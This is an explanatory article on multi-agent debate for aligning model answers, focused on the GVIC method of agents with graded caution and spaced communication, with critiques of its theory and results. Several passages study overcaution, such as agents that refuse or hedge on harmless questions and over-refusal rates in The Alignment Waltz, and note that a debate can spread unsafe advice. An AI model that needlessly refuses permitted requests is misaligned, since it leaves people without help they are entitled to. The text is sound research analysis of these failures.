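# Multi-Agent Debate for Value Alignment and the Role of Interval Communication

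## What is multi-agent debate, and how could it align a model's answers with human values?

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model answer the same question, read some of one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each instance, called an agent, is a running copy of a model with its own prompt (the written instructions that come before the question). The agents may all be copies of one model, or they may run models from different companies. At the end, some rule, often a vote, turns their answers into one.

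*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known early version of multi-agent debate. It used gpt-3.5, a now outdated model, to improve reasoning and factual accuracy rather than values. Others took the idea up quickly. For *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), Motger, Oriol and colleagues gathered 141 studies in searches that ended in July 2025, with 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from the part of 2025 they covered. They found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer, some don't, and some add a judge to run the debate. Their own working definition requires two or more AI agents to discuss the same task, with room for opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model that criticises its own draft and a team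 of agents that split a job into parts and pass the pieces along.

### One request, followed through the loop

In *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2024) illustrate GVIC, their method of debate among agents with different levels of caution, with a message from someone who loves crocodiles, would like to keep one as a pet, and wants to know where to buy one. The request is a good test because the right reply isn't obvious. The person may be a serious keeper with land and a licence, or may have nowhere suitable to keep a crocodile.

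Each agent first answers alone, so the answers differ only because of randomness in text generation or differences in the agents' prompts or underlying models. For example, an agent prompted to assume that the question is innocent might give detailed steps for finding a seller, while one prompted to assume possible harm might refuse and warn about the danger.

The agents then exchange answers through the program running the debate, which pastes other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt with an instruction about how to use them. An agent sees only what other agents wrote. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which the instruction for reasoning problems is to "use the insights from all the responses to refine and update your answer".

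Now every agent revises. If three agents gave the answers r₁, r₂ and r₃ to a question q, and each reads all of them, then agent 1's next answer is

r₁′ = f₁(q | r₁, r₂, r₃)

where f₁ stands for agent 1's model together with its prompt. The agent that listed sellers may now add that crocodiles kill people and that the law may require a permit. The agent that refused may concede that the question was a fair one, and suggest a reptile sanctuary or a licensed breeder. But each may also just repeat itself, or the more helpful agent may drop good advice because the others outnumber it. Nothing in the formula makes r₁′ better than r₁. Whether it tends to be better is an empirical matter, and most of the disagreement about debate is over exactly that.

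In each round of a debate, every agent gives or revises an answer, and a debate usually runs for a few rounds. After the last round, the program has to produce one reply. For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, it can take the most frequent answer. Free-text replies about crocodiles will almost never match word for word, so Zou and colleagues have a model synthesise them instead. The synthesis determines how much of the warning and how much of the advice remains, so the quality of the final reply may depend as much on this step as on the debate.

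The loop doesn't specify which answers each agent reads. Usually every agent reads all the others' answers, a design that Motger and colleagues think the field adopted by convention rather than after systematic comparison. They count roughly a dozen such design decisions in any debate system, and warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't report these decisions.

"Interval communication" is one way to decide which agents read each other's answers. In the literature, "interval" refers to the spacing between agents. For example, if Zou and colleagues line up six agents from least to most cautious, agent 1 exchanges answers with agents 3 and 5, and agent 2 with agents 4 and 6. How often agents exchange answers, and whether they speak in turn or all at once, is a separate question of timing. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how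 such agents communicate, similarly distinguishes a system's architecture, which determines who can talk to whom, from its strategy, which determines when and in what order they talk.

### A different idea with the same name

Irving, Christiano and Amodei used "debate" in a different sense in *AI safety via debate* (2018), five years before Du and colleagues. Working at OpenAI, they wanted to know how a person could supervise a system that understands a task better than the person does. They proposed a contest in which two agents receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the verdict is the reward used to train both.

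Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Two capable opponents, each looking for the other's weakest point, narrow the debate to a single line of argument, so the judge only has to judge the end of that line rather than weigh every consideration for and against every destination. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "wait, no, Hawaii", she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

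The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim partly by an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can do only quick checks can verify proposed solutions to problems in roughly the class NP. By watching two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. The paper's experimental support is small. A classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its lie beforehand, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Unlike the classifier, people have prior opinions, and Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who already believes a falsehood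 may not be argued out of it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later tested debate with people in these roles and reports that judges with only limited access to a source text could discern the truth from debates about it.

In the joint revision of Du and colleagues, an agent that changes its answer after reading a better one is following its prompt, whereas in the contest it has conceded. Joint revision happens while the user waits for a reply. The contest is a training method, and a system trained with it can answer without debating. The contest also needs a judge and a reward for winning, while joint revision needs neither.

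So evidence for one kind of debate is weak evidence for the other. Even if honest debaters beat liars in front of a human judge, five copies of a chatbot may not write a better reply after considering each other's views. Some systems combine the two, with agents that argue "tit for tat" before a model acting as judge. But most of the work on values and on communication patterns concerns joint revision, so from here on "debate" without a qualifier means joint revision.

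### What would count as better aligned?

*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines value alignment as ensuring that an AI system's goals, preferences and behaviour agree with the core values of individuals, groups or institutions. It treats this as the highest level of alignment, at which a system must tell right from wrong. The lower levels are following instructions, understanding what the person intended, and matching what people prefer. The paper also separates the normative question of which values a system should follow from the technical question of how to get it to follow them. Debate addresses the technical question. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agents should argue towards, and Zeng and colleagues point out that no unified framework of values exists to settle that.

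Experiments therefore use two narrower criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the person asking, and harmlessness is how far it avoids causing harm. Zou and colleagues express them as the probabilities that a given response is helpful and that it is harmless. A response can meet one criterion and fail the other. For example, a flat refusal to discuss crocodiles is harmless but nearly useless, while giving a crocodile seller's address with no warning is helpful but harmful. On the ladder of Zeng and colleagues, such scores seem closer to measuring preferences than values in the full sense, because they record which answer a rater liked better. A method could score well on them without improving a model's moral judgement.

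The raters also supply the data for the usual way of aligning models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response people would choose, and the main model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. This takes a great deal of human labelling and two stages of training. AI feedback also changes the model itself, but another model compares the responses. This saves human labour but requires running a capable model many times.

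Researchers also use models to grade experiments. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two systems' answers to the same question and record a win, a tie or a loss, swapping the order of the answers so that neither gained from coming first. They compute a net win rate by subtracting losses from wins and dividing by the number of comparisons, so a system with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses scores 20%. Model judges are cheap and fast, but biased. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models to mark other models' multiple-choice answers and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture. This happens because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. When both competing systems run on the same base model, some of this favouritism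 should cancel out, but what counts as alignment still depends on the judge's standard for a harmless answer.

Debate might improve three different things. The most immediate is the answer a user gets now, so the crocodile enthusiast receives a more useful and more careful reply. Improving that answer doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so a single copy asked the same question tomorrow may still give the original bad reply.

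Debate might instead improve the labels used in preference training. In their alignment-labelling task, Li and colleagues prompt each agent to act as an expert rater and choose which of two dialogues contains the more helpful and honest response. The agents discuss the choice, then answer A or B. A vote works well for this task, and researchers can score the result against people's choices. Better labels improve a model's alignment only if someone then trains the model on them.

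The third target is the model's lasting dispositions, or how it tends to behave when no debate is running. Irving and colleagues had these in mind when they described alignment as a problem for training time that is hard to repair afterwards. Joint revision doesn't change dispositions by itself. One way to connect the two is Du and colleagues' suggestion to distil debates back into the model, training it on what the debates produced so that one copy learns to answer as the group would. This further step can fail in its own ways, and better answers from debate don't show that it has worked. Better answers may be enough for a company that runs debate on every request, but they shouldn't satisfy someone worried about what a model would do unsupervised.

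### Why it might work, and the obvious worry

Multi-agent debate may raise considerations that any single reply would have missed, because two copies of a model can answer the same question differently, and different prompts can widen the difference. This seems especially plausible for borderline requests, where a good reply often combines things that separate agents noticed, such as the legal route, the danger, and the fact that the person probably means no harm. Exchanging answers also gives agents a chance to correct each other, and spotting a gap in a finished answer can be easier than writing a complete one from nothing. Debate works through prompts, with no retraining or new human labels, so people can use it with models they reach only through a company's interface. It takes more computing time, since every agent has to write in every round.

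Du and colleagues also saw their agents sometimes converge on a wrong answer, and the agreement made the error look settled.

That is most likely when the agents already make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each get a fifth of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on about a tenth of questions, so there is usually a correct majority that can correct a mistaken agent. If they all fail on the same questions, the group is wrong a fifth of the time, just like one agent, and reading each other's answers can't supply the fact they all lack.

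Real models are closer to the second case than one would like. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on a leaderboard with 71 models and over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after allowing for who built them, which suggests that newer and stronger models won't reduce this overlap simply by being stronger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

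These figures concern facts and predictions, so they shouldn't be applied directly to values, where it is often unclear what counts as an error. But the worry seems to apply there too, because models trained on similar text and preference data may well share blind spots about harm, as well as excessive caution. Many debates use copies of a single model, which should overlap even more. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, though less than one might expect. A simpler remedy is to give the copies different instructions, so that they at least start from different assumptions about the person asking, though instructions can't supply knowledge the model never had.

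## Can agents with different levels of caution balance helpfulness and harmlessness?

GVIC gives every copy of the model the same question but a different assumption about how dangerous that question is. Zou and colleagues call the strength of this assumption vigilance and number the N agents from least to most vigilant (v₁ < v₂ < … < v_N). Agent 1 assumes that a truthful answer is safe and concentrates on being useful. Agent N assumes that a truthful answer may put society at risk, so it looks for hazards and tries to guide the person towards better values. In the paper's six-agent illustration, the third agent assesses the question neutrally.

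Agent N is more vigilant than agent 1 because its prompt describes harm as more likely, not because it is told to care more about harm. The two therefore differ over facts rather than values. This seems a sensible way to divide up a borderline request, because whether an answer does damage often depends on the asker's intentions, which a model can't observe. One agent writes a reply suited to an honest asker, and another writes one suited to a dangerous asker. Five copies with identical prompts might never produce both.

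However, an agent's assumption about a question isn't evidence of whether the question is harmful. If someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, agent N's assumption of harm is false and its warnings are useless. If someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, agent 1 is wrong to assume the request is harmless, and a good final reply should keep almost nothing it wrote. A compromise between the two agents would be a mistake in both cases. Some agent has to work out which assumption fits the question, and GVIC doesn't give any agent that job. The agents may manage it anyway, since even an old model can tell that only the second request is harmful. In that case, much of the credit belongs to the model's own judgement in the later rounds, and less to the graded caution.

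The balancing is supposed to happen in these later rounds, when each agent reads a few of the others' answers and revises its own. Zou and colleagues expect the less vigilant agents to take up the warnings and the more vigilant ones to take up the useful content, until the answers converge. Their notation leaves it unclear whether an agent keeps its premise while it revises. The formula for the opening answer includes the vigilance level v_k, but the formula for revised answers includes only the question and the answers the agent has read. If the premise stays in the prompt, agent N must go on assuming danger even after another agent has explained why the question is innocent. If the premise is dropped, the agents are again identical copies that differ only in what they have read. These two systems could behave quite differently, and the paper doesn't include prompts that would show which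 one the experiment used.

Zou and colleagues also don't specify which model merges the answers after the last round, or what instruction it follows when one answer is helpful and another is a refusal.

### The score and the upper bounds

The theory behind GVIC starts from the two probabilities defined earlier, H(r) for how helpful a response r is and S(r) for how harmless it is. It combines them into one score:

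Q = αH + βS

The weights α and β set how much each quality counts. The target of the debate, r\*, is the answer with the highest Q that any agent gives in any round.

The case for mixing levels of vigilance then rests on upper bounds. Imagine a list of every response that agent k could give to the question. Let H_k^max be the helpfulness of the most helpful response on the list, and S_k^max the harmlessness of the most harmless one. If r\* comes from one of these lists, then

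H(r\*) ≤ max_k H_k^max  and  S(r\*) ≤ max_k S_k^max

The best answer can't be more helpful than the most helpful answer any agent could have written, or more harmless than the most harmless one. (Zou and colleagues put α and β inside these bounds, which must be a slip. With α at one half, no best answer could have a helpfulness above one half.) Agent 1 should be able to write the most helpful answer, and agent N the most harmless. A group that contains both therefore has higher limits on helpfulness and harmlessness than a group of moderately cautious agents, and Zou and colleagues conclude that its best answer may be both more helpful and more harmless.

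As printed, the inequality that Zou and colleagues use to rank the agents makes the more vigilant agent more helpful and less harmless. This contradicts all of the surrounding text, so the sensible reading is that more vigilance means less help and less harm. That is still an assumption about how well models follow such prompts, and the paper doesn't report the scores for separate vigilance levels that would confirm it.

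A bigger problem is that raising the maximum helpfulness and harmlessness in a group doesn't by itself improve the group's best answer. Suppose there are three possible answers to the crocodile question, with invented scores and weights of one half. A list of sellers has H = 0.9 and S = 0.4, so Q = 0.65. A refusal with a warning has H = 0.3 and S = 0.95, so Q = 0.625. A plain answer from a neutral agent, with some advice and some caution, has H = 0.7 and S = 0.75, so Q = 0.725. An answer that reached both maximums, 0.9 and 0.95, would score 0.925, but no agent has written one, and the argument doesn't establish that any agent could. The neutral answer is the best of the three, so adding the other two agents raised both maximums without improving the best answer. The further claim by Zou and colleagues, that the helpfulness of r\* is proportional to agent 1's maximum and its harmlessness to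 agent N's, therefore doesn't follow.

Ideally, debate produces a fourth answer that combines the best parts of the others, but the bounds are of little use for such an answer. If the lists hold only what each agent would write alone, the combined answer may be on none of them, so the bounds wouldn't apply. If the lists hold everything an agent might write after reading any set of other answers, the bounds are true but very loose, since agent N might write something very helpful after reading agent 1's answer. Either way, the argument gives a reason to try different prompts but doesn't predict how well they will work.

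A guarantee that revision improves answers would close the gap. Zou and colleagues write that Q for each agent is at least as high in each round as in the one before, "in most cases". They offer no derivation, and an agent can drop good advice as easily as it can add some. Their experiments show average gains over the rounds, which support the claim better than the formula does, but many individual answers could still have gotten worse.

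A system must measure H and S to pick the answer with the highest Q, and GVIC has no component that does this. It merges the final answers instead, so r\* is the designers' goal rather than something the program computes. Zou and colleagues come close to conceding this when they list reward functions for helpfulness and harmlessness as future work. Agreement among the agents can't replace these measurements. Debates often end in unanimous answers, as *From Debate to Decision* (2026) points out, but a unanimous answer can still be wrong. A final model that reads the whole debate isn't a reliable judge either. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that such a model can adopt unsafe advice from a five-agent debate, even though single agents reject that advice.

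A working scorer would also need values for α and β, and Zou and colleagues give none. In the crocodile example, weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness make the refusal the best answer, with a score of 0.82. Reversing the weights makes the list of sellers the best answer, with a score of 0.80. Choosing α and β therefore means answering the normative question that Zeng and colleagues separate from the technical one. A weighted sum may also be the wrong rule, because it lets enough helpfulness outweigh any amount of harm, whereas most people would want some requests refused however useful the answer. Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues describe the goal as the most useful answer that keeps harm to a minimum. That is closer to a limit on harm than a weight on it, and it could pick a different answer.

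### What the experiment found

The method might still work, whatever the state of the theory. Zou and colleagues tested it on five base models, using five agents and three rounds of debate, with three agents in each exchange. Three of the models were versions of Wizard-Vicuna Uncensored with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, which they class as unaligned. The two aligned models were Aligner 7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

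The questions came from four public datasets, with 100 drawn at random from each. SAFE-RLHF has harmful instructions in 14 categories, including insults and invasions of privacy. Harmless, Helpful and Red Team Attempts are parts of one larger collection made for training assistants. Harmless tests whether a model avoids harmful content, Helpful tests how useful its replies are, and Red Team Attempts contains efforts to trick a model into misbehaving. (Zou and colleagues label this last task fraud prevention, which is narrower than what the dataset measures.)

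GPT-4 compared GVIC's answer to each question with a single agent's answer and, separately, with the answer from an ordinary debate in which every agent reads every other agent's output. It judged each pair in both orders. With GPT-3.5 on SAFE-RLHF, GVIC had 52 wins, 41 ties and 7 losses against a single agent, a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 45%.

The table gives GVIC's net win rates in per cent. In each cell, the first number is its lead over a single agent and the second is its lead over ordinary debate.

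| Base model | SAFE-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | Red Team Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-Vicuna 7B | 25 / 15 | 29 / 22 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 13 |
| Wizard-Vicuna 13B | 26 / 20 | 33 / 24 | 16 / 12 | 28 / 15 |
| Wizard-Vicuna 30B | 31 / 19 | 34 / 26 | 17 / 7 | 24 / 16 |
| Aligner 7B | 29 / 16 | 31 / 21 | 19 / 5 | 24 / 17 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45 / 25 | 47 / 36 | 22 / 10 | 45 / 27 |

GVIC came out ahead in all 40 comparisons, with the largest leads on harmful requests and the smallest on helpfulness. The Helpful results matter most for the question of balance, because they show whether a panel with several cautious agents hedges or refuses too much on ordinary questions. On this evidence, it doesn't do so enough to lose to a single agent overall. Zou and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness gains are small because one agent already writes fairly useful answers. That may be right, but the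 cautious agents could also be offsetting some of the helpfulness the others add. With GPT-3.5, GVIC lost to the single agent on 26 of the 100 Helpful questions, compared with 7 on SAFE-RLHF.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that aligned models gain more than unaligned ones. The table supports this for GPT-3.5 but hardly for Aligner, whose net win rate of 29% on SAFE-RLHF is slightly below the 31% of the largest uncensored model. However, the same net win rate can come from very different numbers of ties and losses. Aligner's 29% comes from 43 wins, 43 ties and 14 losses, while the smallest Wizard-Vicuna's 29% on Harmless comes from 63 wins, 3 ties and 34 losses. The difference matters for safety because the second system gave a worse answer than a single agent on a third of the questions. Excluding ties on SAFE-RLHF, GVIC won 64% to 67% of comparisons with the uncensored models, 75% with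 Aligner and 88% with GPT-3.5. This gives the claim some support, though it would be more accurate to say that aligned models lose less often. GPT-3.5 also differs from the other four models in its maker, size and training, and one model isn't enough to tell which of these made the difference. Among the uncensored models, going from 13 to 30 billion parameters changed little.

More rounds of debate helped, but each round added less than the one before. On SAFE-RLHF, both GVIC and ordinary debate improved on a single agent as the rounds went on, and GVIC gained faster. Zou and colleagues judged three rounds a good compromise between quality and resource use.

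### How much weight the numbers can bear

A net win rate measures how often one answer beats another, not by how much. Zou and colleagues overlook this in a chart that subtracts GVIC's lead from one and treats the remainder as relative performance. On Harmless, GVIC's lead of 47% means only that it won 47 more comparisons than it lost out of every 100, but the chart reports that a single agent achieves 53% of GVIC's performance. By the same calculation, the single agent's performance would be zero if GVIC's answer were very slightly better on every question.

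A hundred questions is also a small sample, and the paper has no error bars. A rough calculation that treats the questions as independent gives a range of 33% to 57% for the 45% lead on SAFE-RLHF, so chance probably doesn't explain it. For the 10% lead over ordinary debate on Helpful, the range is about −6% to 26%. None of the five leads in that comparison would be convincing alone. All five are positive, which suggests a small real advantage, but they probably come from the same 100 questions, so the same chance effect may have influenced them all.

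The reliance on GPT-4 as the only judge matters more than the sample size, because no person rated any of the answers. Swapping the order of the answers addresses position bias, but not the tendency of model judges to favour longer answers. A reply merged from several drafts, some with practical steps and some with warnings, is probably longer than a reply from one agent, but Zou and colleagues don't report lengths or the instruction GPT-4 followed. Readers also can't tell whether a win on a harmful request means that GVIC refused where the single agent complied, or that both refused and GVIC did so more gracefully. In the second case, the win would mostly reflect better tone rather than a real gain in safety.

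The comparisons also give GVIC some built-in advantages. Five agents over three rounds write about fifteen answers, while a single agent writes one, and the study has no control group of five agents that never communicate. GVIC differs from ordinary debate in both its prompts and its rule for which answers each agent reads, so the main table can't show how much of its lead comes from vigilance. Zou and colleagues separated the two changes on one dataset, and the result depended heavily on the communication pattern.

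All the base models are now old, and GPT-3.5 was behind the frontier even when the paper came out in December 2024. In *RedDebate* (2025), Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had unsafe rates of only 5.5% and 9.0% at the first step of a debate about harmful prompts. A method that helps mainly on harmful requests would have less to improve in newer models such as these. Borderline questions may be the harder problem for newer models. GVIC's design should help with such questions, but none of its four datasets isolates them.

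No replication of GVIC seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any released code, peer-reviewed version or test on models from 2025 or 2026. Without the original prompts, anyone replicating it would have to invent the vigilance levels and the synthesis step, and any failure could be due to the wording of their prompts. The 45% is therefore one team's result on one old model with one judge, and a careful replication would probably find a smaller figure.

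Later work also uses agents of unequal strictness. *BARRED* (2026) uses debate to prepare training data for guardrails, the models that check text against a policy. One agent leans towards catching every case in which a criterion holds, at the risk of false alarms. The other allows no leeway in interpretation. When they disagree, each reads the other's reasons and is warned not to switch automatically. The output is either true or false, so the program can check whether the agents agree and never has to blend a refusal with directions. Graded caution may be easier to use for such labels than for free-text replies, although agreement doesn't make a label correct.

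### Scoring the two failures separately

A better test of balance would count unsafe replies and needless refusals separately, instead of asking a judge which of two answers it prefers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for a related design in *The Alignment Waltz*. One agent answers the user. Another marks whether the answer is unsafe and whether it refuses without good reason, and writes advice if either is true. The first agent then revises once. This is review rather than debate, since only one agent writes replies, but it divides the work similarly. Both agents started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

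They measured unsafe replies on three sets of adversarial prompts, and over-refusals on two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to steal someone's heart. A model again did the marking. The averages, in per cent, were:

| System | Unsafe replies | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| The same, with a safety filter | 9.0 | 29.8 |
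| Answerer and reviewer, prompts only | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| One model, trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Answerer and reviewer, trained together | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The filter, which turns any reply it flags into a refusal, shows the trade-off GVIC is meant to avoid. It cut unsafe replies by two thirds but made over-refusals more common. The two prompted agents cut both errors by about half without any training. This is better evidence than GVIC's own that a division of labour can improve helpfulness and harmlessness together, because a system can't reduce both errors just by becoming more or less cautious.

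Despite the better averages, adding a reviewer made results worse on some test sets. On one of the adversarial sets, the single model had given no unsafe replies, but with a reviewer it gave 3.8%. On one of the harmless sets, over-refusals rose from 6.0% to 7.0%. The prompted pair's gains came on sets where the single model had done badly, with small losses where that model had already done well. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, the reviewer intervened in 42.6% of cases, and the system's length-adjusted win rate fell from 37.2% without the feedback to 32.2% with it. Training reduced the interventions to 6.7% and the loss to 0.6 points. GVIC's cautious agents cannot stay out when a question is plainly harmless, so they might cause a similar loss. The Helpful results are evidence against a large one, but a preference score against a weak single agent could easily miss a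 loss of five points.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a single model with the same reward to see what the reviewer added. The single model achieved most of the trained pair's reduction in over-refusals, with a rate of 8.6% against the pair's 7.6%. But it gave many more unsafe replies, at 12.2% against 3.7%. The second agent seems to have mainly improved safety, since a single model could achieve much of the improvement in helpfulness.

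In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reviewer's advice with a stock sentence based on the correct labels, so the answering agent was always told accurately that its reply was unsafe or its refusal unnecessary. Unsafe replies fell to 7.0%, but over-refusals fell only to 16.6%, a worse result than with the prompted reviewer, whose judgement was fallible. They think that a model asked to drop a refusal has to write something that looks risky, and tends not to do so unless it is given a reason. If that also applies to GVIC, agent N's warning may be enough to make agent 1 more careful, while agent 1's list of crocodile sellers gives agent N no reason to be less careful. The low-vigilance agents would need to argue that the question is innocent, but their prompt only tells them to assume it is.

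Even a trained reviewer scores replies unreliably. Its labels matched the judge's on 70.1% of replies to one adversarial set and 60.6% to one harmless set. The system still reached its low error rates, so a group may not need a very accurate measure of H and S to improve its answers. But this reviewer was trained specifically for those two judgements, while GVIC's agents have only their prompts.

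## What is interval communication, and does it beat other ways of connecting the agents?

Before GVIC, Li and colleagues had already questioned the habit of letting every agent read every other. They describe a communication pattern by its density, the share of possible links that it uses:

D = 2E / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of agents and E is the number of pairs that read each other's answers. The debates had six agents, which makes 15 possible pairs. Full connection uses all 15, so its density is 1. In neighbour communication, the agents form a ring and each reads the two next to it. That uses six pairs, so the density is 0.4.

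A sparser pattern takes less compute because each agent has less to read. With six fully connected agents, each agent reads five other answers and its own when revising. In a ring, it reads two others and its own, which is half as many. This reduces only the text going into the model, not the text the agents write.

On reasoning problems, Li and colleagues found that sparse debates did about as well as fully connected ones or better. Their alignment-labelling experiments are more relevant here because they scored the agents' choices against people's. The dialogues came from Anthropic-HH, which also supplied three of GVIC's four datasets. When the agents judged helpfulness, switching from full to sparse connection raised agreement with the human labels from 58.5% to 59.0% for GPT-3.5, and from 65.5% to 66.6% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The sparse debates had about half the input cost.

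Such small gains don't show that sparse debate produces better labels. Suppose that on a tenth of the dialogue pairs, one pattern matched the human label and the other didn't. A gain of half a point would then need about 16,000 pairs to be two standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and Mistral's 1.1 points would need about 3,300. It is safer to conclude that the agents could read half as much without labelling noticeably worse. Neither model was very good at the task, given that a coin toss would agree with the human labels half the time. The choice of model made a difference of seven points, several times more than the choice of pattern.

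Reading less may do no harm, or may even help, partly because long inputs can be a problem. Zou and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who say that a model may understand its input less well when the input is too long. Another possible reason is that sparse connection slows agreement. If four of six fully connected agents start with the same answer, the other two see that majority in the first exchange and may adopt its answer. In a ring, those two might be neighbours, so each has some support and can keep its answer for another round, which helps if they are right but does harm if they are wrong. There may also be a best amount of sparsity. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Shen and colleagues, which found that moderately sparse connection can limit the spread of errors while still letting useful information through.

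### How the interval rule works

A neighbour ring suits GVIC poorly because, if the agents are arranged in order of vigilance, most of them read the two agents whose assumptions are closest to their own. Agent 3 would read agents 2 and 4, whose replies to the crocodile enthusiast may be much like its own. Zou and colleagues therefore keep the ring but make each agent skip some of its neighbours.

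The designer first chooses m, the number of answers each agent considers, including its own. The spacing is then

g = ⌈N/m⌉

which means N divided by m, rounded up. Agent k reads agents k + g, k + 2g and so on, up to k + (m − 1)g. Whenever the count passes N, it starts again from 1.

Each of the N agents reads m − 1 others, so one exchange takes N(m − 1) messages, compared with N(N − 1) under full connection. With m = 3, five agents send 10 messages instead of 20, and twenty agents send 40 instead of 380. However, a neighbour ring also sends two messages to each agent, so it uses the same number of messages as interval communication when m = 3. In that case, spacing the agents out is worthwhile over a ring only if it leads to better answers.

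Halving the messages also seems to reduce total token use by much less than half (tokens are words or parts of words). Each GVIC agent rereads its own answer, so the five agents together read 15 answers instead of 25, or 40% fewer, and they write just as much as before. *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the total for a different method with the same number of links, five agents with two sources each. It used about 32,300 tokens per question, 12% less than the 36,700 used with full connection. The agents in *PEAR* write critiques of one another, so GVIC's saving may differ.

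### Five agents: one new source each

The experiments used N = 5 and m = 3, which gives a spacing of 2. Each agent reads the agents two and four places ahead of it. But in a ring of five, four places ahead is one place behind, so one of the two is its immediate neighbour.

| Agent | Reads in a neighbour ring | Reads under the interval rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
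| 3 | 4 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| 4 | 5 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 |

The neighbour ring and the interval rule differ in only one source per agent. They also have similar gaps in vigilance between a reader and its source. If the levels are evenly spaced, the gap averages 1.6 levels in the neighbour ring and 2.0 under the interval rule. It also averages 2.0 under full connection, so interval communication gives these agents the same average contrast in views as ordinary debate, with less to read.

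These averages follow from a simple formula. If every agent reads the one d places ahead, then N − d of them read an agent d levels higher. The other d pass the end of the ring and read an agent N − d levels lower. The mean gap is therefore

2d(N − d) / N

With five agents, the mean gap in caution between an agent and its source is 2.4 when the source is two places ahead and 1.6 when it is four places ahead. The interval rule uses both sources, so its mean gap is 2.0. Reading two places ahead and two places behind would raise this to 2.4 for the same number of messages. So with five agents, GVIC's rule isn't the best choice even for its own aim of linking agents with different levels of caution.

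The links also run in one direction. Agent 1 reads agent 5, but agent 5 reads only agents 2 and 4. No two of the five agents read each other, whereas in a neighbour ring every link goes both ways. This fits poorly with the two-way exchange of warnings and useful content that GVIC is meant to produce. Agent 5, the most cautious, never directly reads the reply of the agent that tried hardest to be useful. It gets that content only through the new answers of agents 2 and 4, and either might leave out the part about where to find a licensed breeder.

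In both patterns, an answer can influence all five agents within two exchanges, so spacing doesn't spread information faster here either. Full connection takes only one exchange.

All of this assumes that the neighbour pattern is a closed ring, with agents 1 and 5 as neighbours. Zou and colleagues define neighbours as agents k − 1 and k + 1 but don't say what happens at the ends. If the agents are in a row, agents 1 and 5 have only one source each and the mean gap falls to 1.0. The interval rule would then be a bigger change. Their figure of 2N messages for neighbour communication fits a closed ring better, but it's unclear which version they ran.

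If spacing matters, its effect should be much easier to detect with eleven agents than with five. Eleven agents with m = 3 have a spacing of 4. The mean gap between connected agents would be 4.7 levels, compared with 1.8 in a neighbour ring and 4.0 under full connection.

### Six agents: two separate debates

In the six-agent illustration by Zou and colleagues, m = 3 and the spacing is again 2. Agents 1, 3 and 5 read only one another's answers, and so do agents 2, 4 and 6. The agents therefore hold two separate debates, and no answer from one reaches the other in any round.

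On average, each agent reads answers that contrast more with its own than in the five-agent version. The mean gap in caution between connected agents is 2.7 levels, compared with 1.7 in a neighbour ring of six and 2.3 under full connection. But the least cautious agent never receives the most cautious agent's warnings, and the most cautious agent never receives the least cautious one's useful advice. The two groups also differ in their average caution, since one has levels 1, 3 and 5 and the other has levels 2, 4 and 6. If they settle on different replies, the model that merges the final answers has to reconcile them, which the debate was supposed to do.

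This contradicts the claim by Zou and colleagues that all the agents eventually engage with one another. They support the claim with an equation. For each agent k, they list the agents whose answers it considers:

{k, k + g, k + 2g, …, k + (m − 1)g}

The paper then notes that the combined lists of all N agents contain every agent from 1 to N, but this is true only because each agent is on its own list. The equation would still hold if no agent read anyone else's answer, so it can't show that the agents all communicate.

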